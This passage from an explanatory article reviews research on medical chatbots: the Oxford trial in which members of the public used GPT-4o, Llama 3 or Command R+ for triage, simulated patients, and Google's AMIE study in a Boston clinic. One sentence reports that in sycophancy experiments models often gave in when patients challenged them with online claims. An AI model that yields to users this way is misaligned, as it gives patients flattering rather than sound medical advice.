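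They then said which service they needed (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance) and which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. Their combined lists became the answer key. The cases included a common cold, gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain.

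Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Each group gave 600 answers, at most two per person. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions directly.

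| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

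The chatbots did not help people choose the right level of care. About 43% of answers were right, with no significant difference between the chatbot users and the control group. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. Yet participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions, so satisfaction is a poor sign that a chatbot has helped.

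The fall from over 90% to about a third probably exaggerates how much the conversations reduced accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model asked to name every relevant condition is likely to give a longer list, which has more chances of a match. The gap is much smaller for the level of care, where participants and models both had to pick exactly one. For Llama 3, that gap could be due to chance.

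### Where the conversations broke down

The second row of the table shows that the loss occurred in two stages. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the whole scenario but in only 65.7% of conversations, so part of the loss occurred before it gave its suggestions. Participants then left many of its correct suggestions out of their answers. At most about half of those who heard a relevant condition from GPT-4o can have named one in their answer (34.5/65.7).

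To find out what information was missing, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to the diagnosis.

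These participants read their symptoms in a written description. Real patients have to notice and remember their own symptoms, but they can also feel where the pain is.

In two conversations about bleeding around the brain, both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly. A sudden, severe headache is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, so GPT-4o had a medical reason to treat the second case as more urgent.

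The first reply was still dangerous. A stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, an infection around the brain. GPT-4o could have asked how quickly the headache started.

The models also made plainer mistakes. One recommended calling a partial American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking yes-or-no questions like "Could this be related to stress?" Others improved it, including one with the kidney stone scenario who corrected Llama 3's initial misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion.

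At the end, participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of those were correct, which is about how often a random pick would be right. Of the conditions that participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so they could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

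A chatbot that lists three possible causes therefore leaves the hardest part to the patient. If the man with the stomach pain hears that he might have an ulcer, reflux or gallstones, he also needs to know which is most likely, why, and what to do tonight.

### Simulated users did not predict real ones

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They gave it the same scenarios and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations, and then answered the same two questions.

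The simulated users did better than the real ones, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied far less than real people, who often disagreed with each other when given the same scenario and chatbot. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

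The simulation hardly showed which cases people find hard. Had it done so, it could have been useful even though its overall scores were too high. For level of care, when simulated users did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. These estimates are rough because each rests on ten scenarios.

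Scores on exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did with a model's help. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

This result doesn't discredit every simulated patient, because the researchers used only one language model with one simple set of instructions. Many benchmarks use stricter designs that control what the patient reveals or make the patient vague and forgetful. Most of those benchmarks also end when the model being tested gives a diagnosis. In the Oxford experiment, the simulated user also had to draw a conclusion from the conversation, and GPT-4o, which played the user, has far more medical knowledge than most people, regardless of its instructions.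 The finding therefore applies most strongly to the step in which a person turns the advice into a decision, which other simulations usually leave out.

### Would newer models do better?

All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

A model with more medical knowledge has little room to improve on naming conditions, because the old models already named a relevant one in over 90% of cases when they had all the facts. Participants using the models fell short of that rate because of what they left out and what they did with the answers. But the old models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average, even with the full scenario, so they often gave users bad advice. A newer model that judged urgency correctly could help considerably, if it obtained the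 facts and gave one clear recommendation.

Newer models also ask about more of the essential topics in KlinikeBench, and questioning seems to matter with real users. In the SymptomAI study, the chatbot was more accurate when it interviewed people than when they led the conversation. But the study scored only the chatbot's list of diagnoses, so it didn't measure whether users reached the right conclusions.

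Another remedy is to train users. Flashman (2026) argues in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that the public needs to learn how to use commercial chatbots for health. Advice such as "say when it started, where it hurts and what medicines you take" would probably have helped the participant with the gallstones scenario. It would help less with facts that seem irrelevant to the patient, like the ibuprofen taken for a sore knee. People who are frightened or in pain are also unlikely to look up instructions first, whereas better questions from the chatbot would reach everyone who uses it.

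Repeating the experiment with current models would be fairly cheap, since participants received £2.25 each, or about £3,000 altogether. But it would need new scenarios, because Bean and colleagues have published theirs along with the conversations, and newer models may have been trained on them. The control group would also be different, because many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results, which was uncommon in 2024.

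### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE with people who were about to see a doctor, whereas the Oxford participants weren't ill and didn't see a doctor afterwards. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE's treatment plans for patient actors were at least as good as doctors' over three visits.

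The study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The participants were patients who had booked "urgent care" visits, which here means prompt appointments for a new complaint. Clinic staff had already checked that none needed emergency care.

The practice scheduled 1,452 such visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 114 started a chat with AMIE and 100 finished it. Seven dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the study's procedure, and five because the system failed. The other two turned out to have concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. Two of the 100 then missed their appointments, leaving 98 for the analysis.

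For the two excluded patients, the reason for the visit in the clinic's records was not what they really wanted to discuss. Case files rarely include this kind of mismatch, and a simulated patient's opening complaint nearly always leads to the illness in the file.

Each patient went through the same steps:

1. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient typed to AMIE on a computer. AMIE asked about the complaint, summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.
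2. A physician watched the whole chat by screen-sharing. The physician had to stop it if somebody was at risk of harm, if the chat greatly distressed the patient, if AMIE might cause clinical harm or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.
3. The patient's doctor received the transcript and a summary, including the possible diagnoses, before the visit. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw.
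4. Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and determined the most reasonable final diagnosis.
5. Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plan with the doctor's, without being told which was which.

### What the clinic study found

The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times. In one case, a physician asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, a physician explained more clearly when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, a physician corrected AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. The first two remarks concern more important tasks, although the wrong date may be the most obvious error, because checking for red flags and safety-netting are the parts of a consultation that protect a patient whose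 diagnosis is wrong.

*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Accounts of the published version give a different count from the preprint's. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) describes minor hallucinations and frequent additions. Six chats would be about 6% of the total, which is too few to call frequent but twice the preprint's figure. The count of six may include small clarifications that the preprint left out.

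AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 73 cases (about 75%) and first in 55 (56%). A suggestion counted if it matched the final diagnosis exactly or was very close to it.

The physicians who compared the plans found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in safety, appropriateness or the quality of the diagnoses. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE considered more diseases, which leads to more tests, because it had less information. It couldn't examine the patient or read the medical records, while the doctors could do both and had AMIE's transcript as well. In consultations with patient actors, AMIE was also no better than doctors at avoiding unnecessary tests.

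Brodeur and colleagues also tracked the probabilities that AMIE assigned to its diagnoses during each chat. AMIE became more certain as the chat went on, whether or not its final list was correct. This is another reason to be cautious about choosing questions by information gain, which relies on the model's own probabilities.

The physicians thought AMIE took histories well. They rated its questions about family history unfavourably in four cases, about past illnesses in two and about medicines in one. Doctors who had read the transcript completed 44 surveys. In 33 they said it helped them prepare for the visit, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, doctors compared the summaries to those of a third-year medical student and said they could spend less of the visit collecting facts.

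The physicians rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four points that both groups assessed, including empathy and how well it dealt with the patient's concerns. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

Patient actors also rated AMIE more favorably than real patients did. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, an earlier experiment with 159 scenarios, actors rated AMIE above primary care physicians on 25 of 26 measures. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings from real patients may reflect a basic limitation of tests with actors. Actors have no private information at stake and no reason to fear the answer, so the gap in trust is not surprising. This gap adds to the Oxford evidence that stand-ins respond differently from the people they represent, although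 the two AMIE studies used different versions of the system.

### How far the clinic results reach

The study was small for a safety test. Even if 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 100 in a row without a stop (0.97¹⁰⁰). The study is therefore good evidence that dangerous conversations were not common among these patients, but it could easily have missed a problem that affects one patient in a hundred.

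These patients were also unusually safe to test AMIE on. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies, mental health complaints, and patients with more than one main complaint, a primary language other than English, or no computer. Half of the participants were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. The supervisors noticed that older patients typed slowly and had long lists of medicines, so the study underrepresented the patients whose histories are hardest to take. AMIE didn't send anyone to an emergency department, so the study can't show whether it would recognise an emergency.

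Everyone knew that a physician was watching, which may have made patients behave better than they would at home. Brodeur and colleagues point out that being watched probably discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with things they had found online. The patients in the sycophancy experiments did challenge the models this way, and the models often gave in.

Every patient in the study talked to AMIE. Without a comparison group of similar patients who went straight to their appointment, nobody can tell whether the chats led to better diagnoses, shorter visits or less worry. The doctors' plans can't replace that group, because the doctors had AMIE's transcript when they made them. The plans didn't differ significantly in safety, but 98 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

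AMIE's suggestions may also have influenced the diagnoses used to grade it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and in many of these it was the conclusion of the patient's doctor, who had often read AMIE's list first. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in the 52 cases than in the 46 confirmed by a test. The difference was not significant, and harmless complaints that need no test may be easier to diagnose, but influence from AMIE's list would produce the same pattern.

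The overall accuracy of 90% combines results from two models. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 chats, but replies were too slow, so Brodeur and colleagues switched it to the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality. However, the total would still be 90% if accuracy had fallen from 94% to 86% after the switch, and with about 50 patients on each model, a fall of that size could be due to chance.

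Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and many of the researchers work for Google. The physicians who rated the conversations and plans also co-wrote the paper. The researchers hid the source of each plan to prevent bias, but this only partly worked. The raters made a guess in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct. The researchers registered the study's design in advance, which makes it harder to drop unwelcome results, and they reported the two measures on which the doctors did better.

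### Services already in use

Some companies already offer AI consultations, and their records cover many more patients than a supervised study can. Brodeur and colleagues summarise a retrospective evaluation by Zeltzer and colleagues, who compared an AI system's initial recommendations with physicians' final ones in virtual urgent care visits. They concluded that the system's diagnoses and plans could be useful in such visits. But the system combined older machine learning with fixed rules and was not a language model, so the result can't be applied to ChatGPT or AMIE.

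Agreement with a doctor is also hard to interpret. Suppose a system recommends an antibiotic for a sore throat and the doctor prescribes it. The doctor may have reached the same conclusion independently or accepted the suggestion to save time, and the doctor and the system may both be wrong if the infection is viral. If the doctor prescribes nothing, the records show that they disagreed but not who was right. To find out, someone has to review the case without knowing who recommended what, or follow the patient long enough to see what happened.

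Most of these services also keep a clinician involved. The French health company Alan requires a physician to rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI limits its system to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis and has it hand over to nurses when necessary. Brodeur and colleagues describe the early results from such services as promising, with few safety interventions. Those results apply to the chatbot and its supervisors together, whereas someone who asks a general chatbot about chest pain has no clinician supervising the exchange.

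The SymptomAI study compared a language model with clinicians' diagnoses on a larger scale, but it could score only cases in which the user had seen a health professional. If the chatbot wrongly reassured someone who then stayed at home, there would be no clinician's diagnosis to compare with.

Google Research presents the Boston study as a milestone in its "evidence roadmap", and the company has also launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care. Studying more patients would help detect rarer errors. To show whether the AI improves care, the study would also need a comparison group that receives care without it.

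### Which study suits which task

No single design covers all five tasks of a consultation. Patient actors, as in the ERNIE Bot experiment, are included here for comparison.

| Task | Patient actors | Role-play by the public (Oxford) | Supervised chats with patients (AMIE) | Records from a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Whether the model finds scripted facts | What people leave out | How complete a real history is | What the model asked |
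| Diagnosis and urgency | Accuracy on cases with a known answer | Which level of care people choose | Accuracy after eight weeks, without emergencies | Agreement with a doctor |
| Examinations | Needed and needless tests | Not covered | Quality of a plan that nobody followed | Whether a doctor ordered the same tests |
| Medicines | Suitability for a scripted patient | Not covered | Quality of a plan that nobody followed | Whether a doctor prescribed the same drugs |
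| Reassurance | How a reply sounds to someone who isn't ill | Not covered | How patients rate the conversation | Whether patients soon come back |

The evidence is weakest for reassurance. In the Boston study, doctors had the impression that patients arrived less anxious, and patients said in interviews that they felt understood, but the supervisors worried that AMIE might reinforce health anxiety. None of this shows whether the patients' worry fell by the right amount. Researchers could test that by asking patients before and after the chat how likely they think a serious illness is, then comparing their answers with the diagnosis eight weeks later.

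Testing a chatbot's advice on urgency requires far more patients than the Boston study had. If 2% of the people who consult a chatbot have an emergency, a study of 98 unselected patients would include about two. To observe ten missed emergencies with a chatbot that misses one in ten, researchers would need 100 emergencies, or about 5,000 patients, and physicians would have to watch every chat closely enough to step in. With role-play, researchers can write as many emergencies as they need without putting anyone at risk. A chatbot that can't get healthy volunteers to choose an ambulance when the scenario calls for one is not ready for a trial with patients who may have an emergency.
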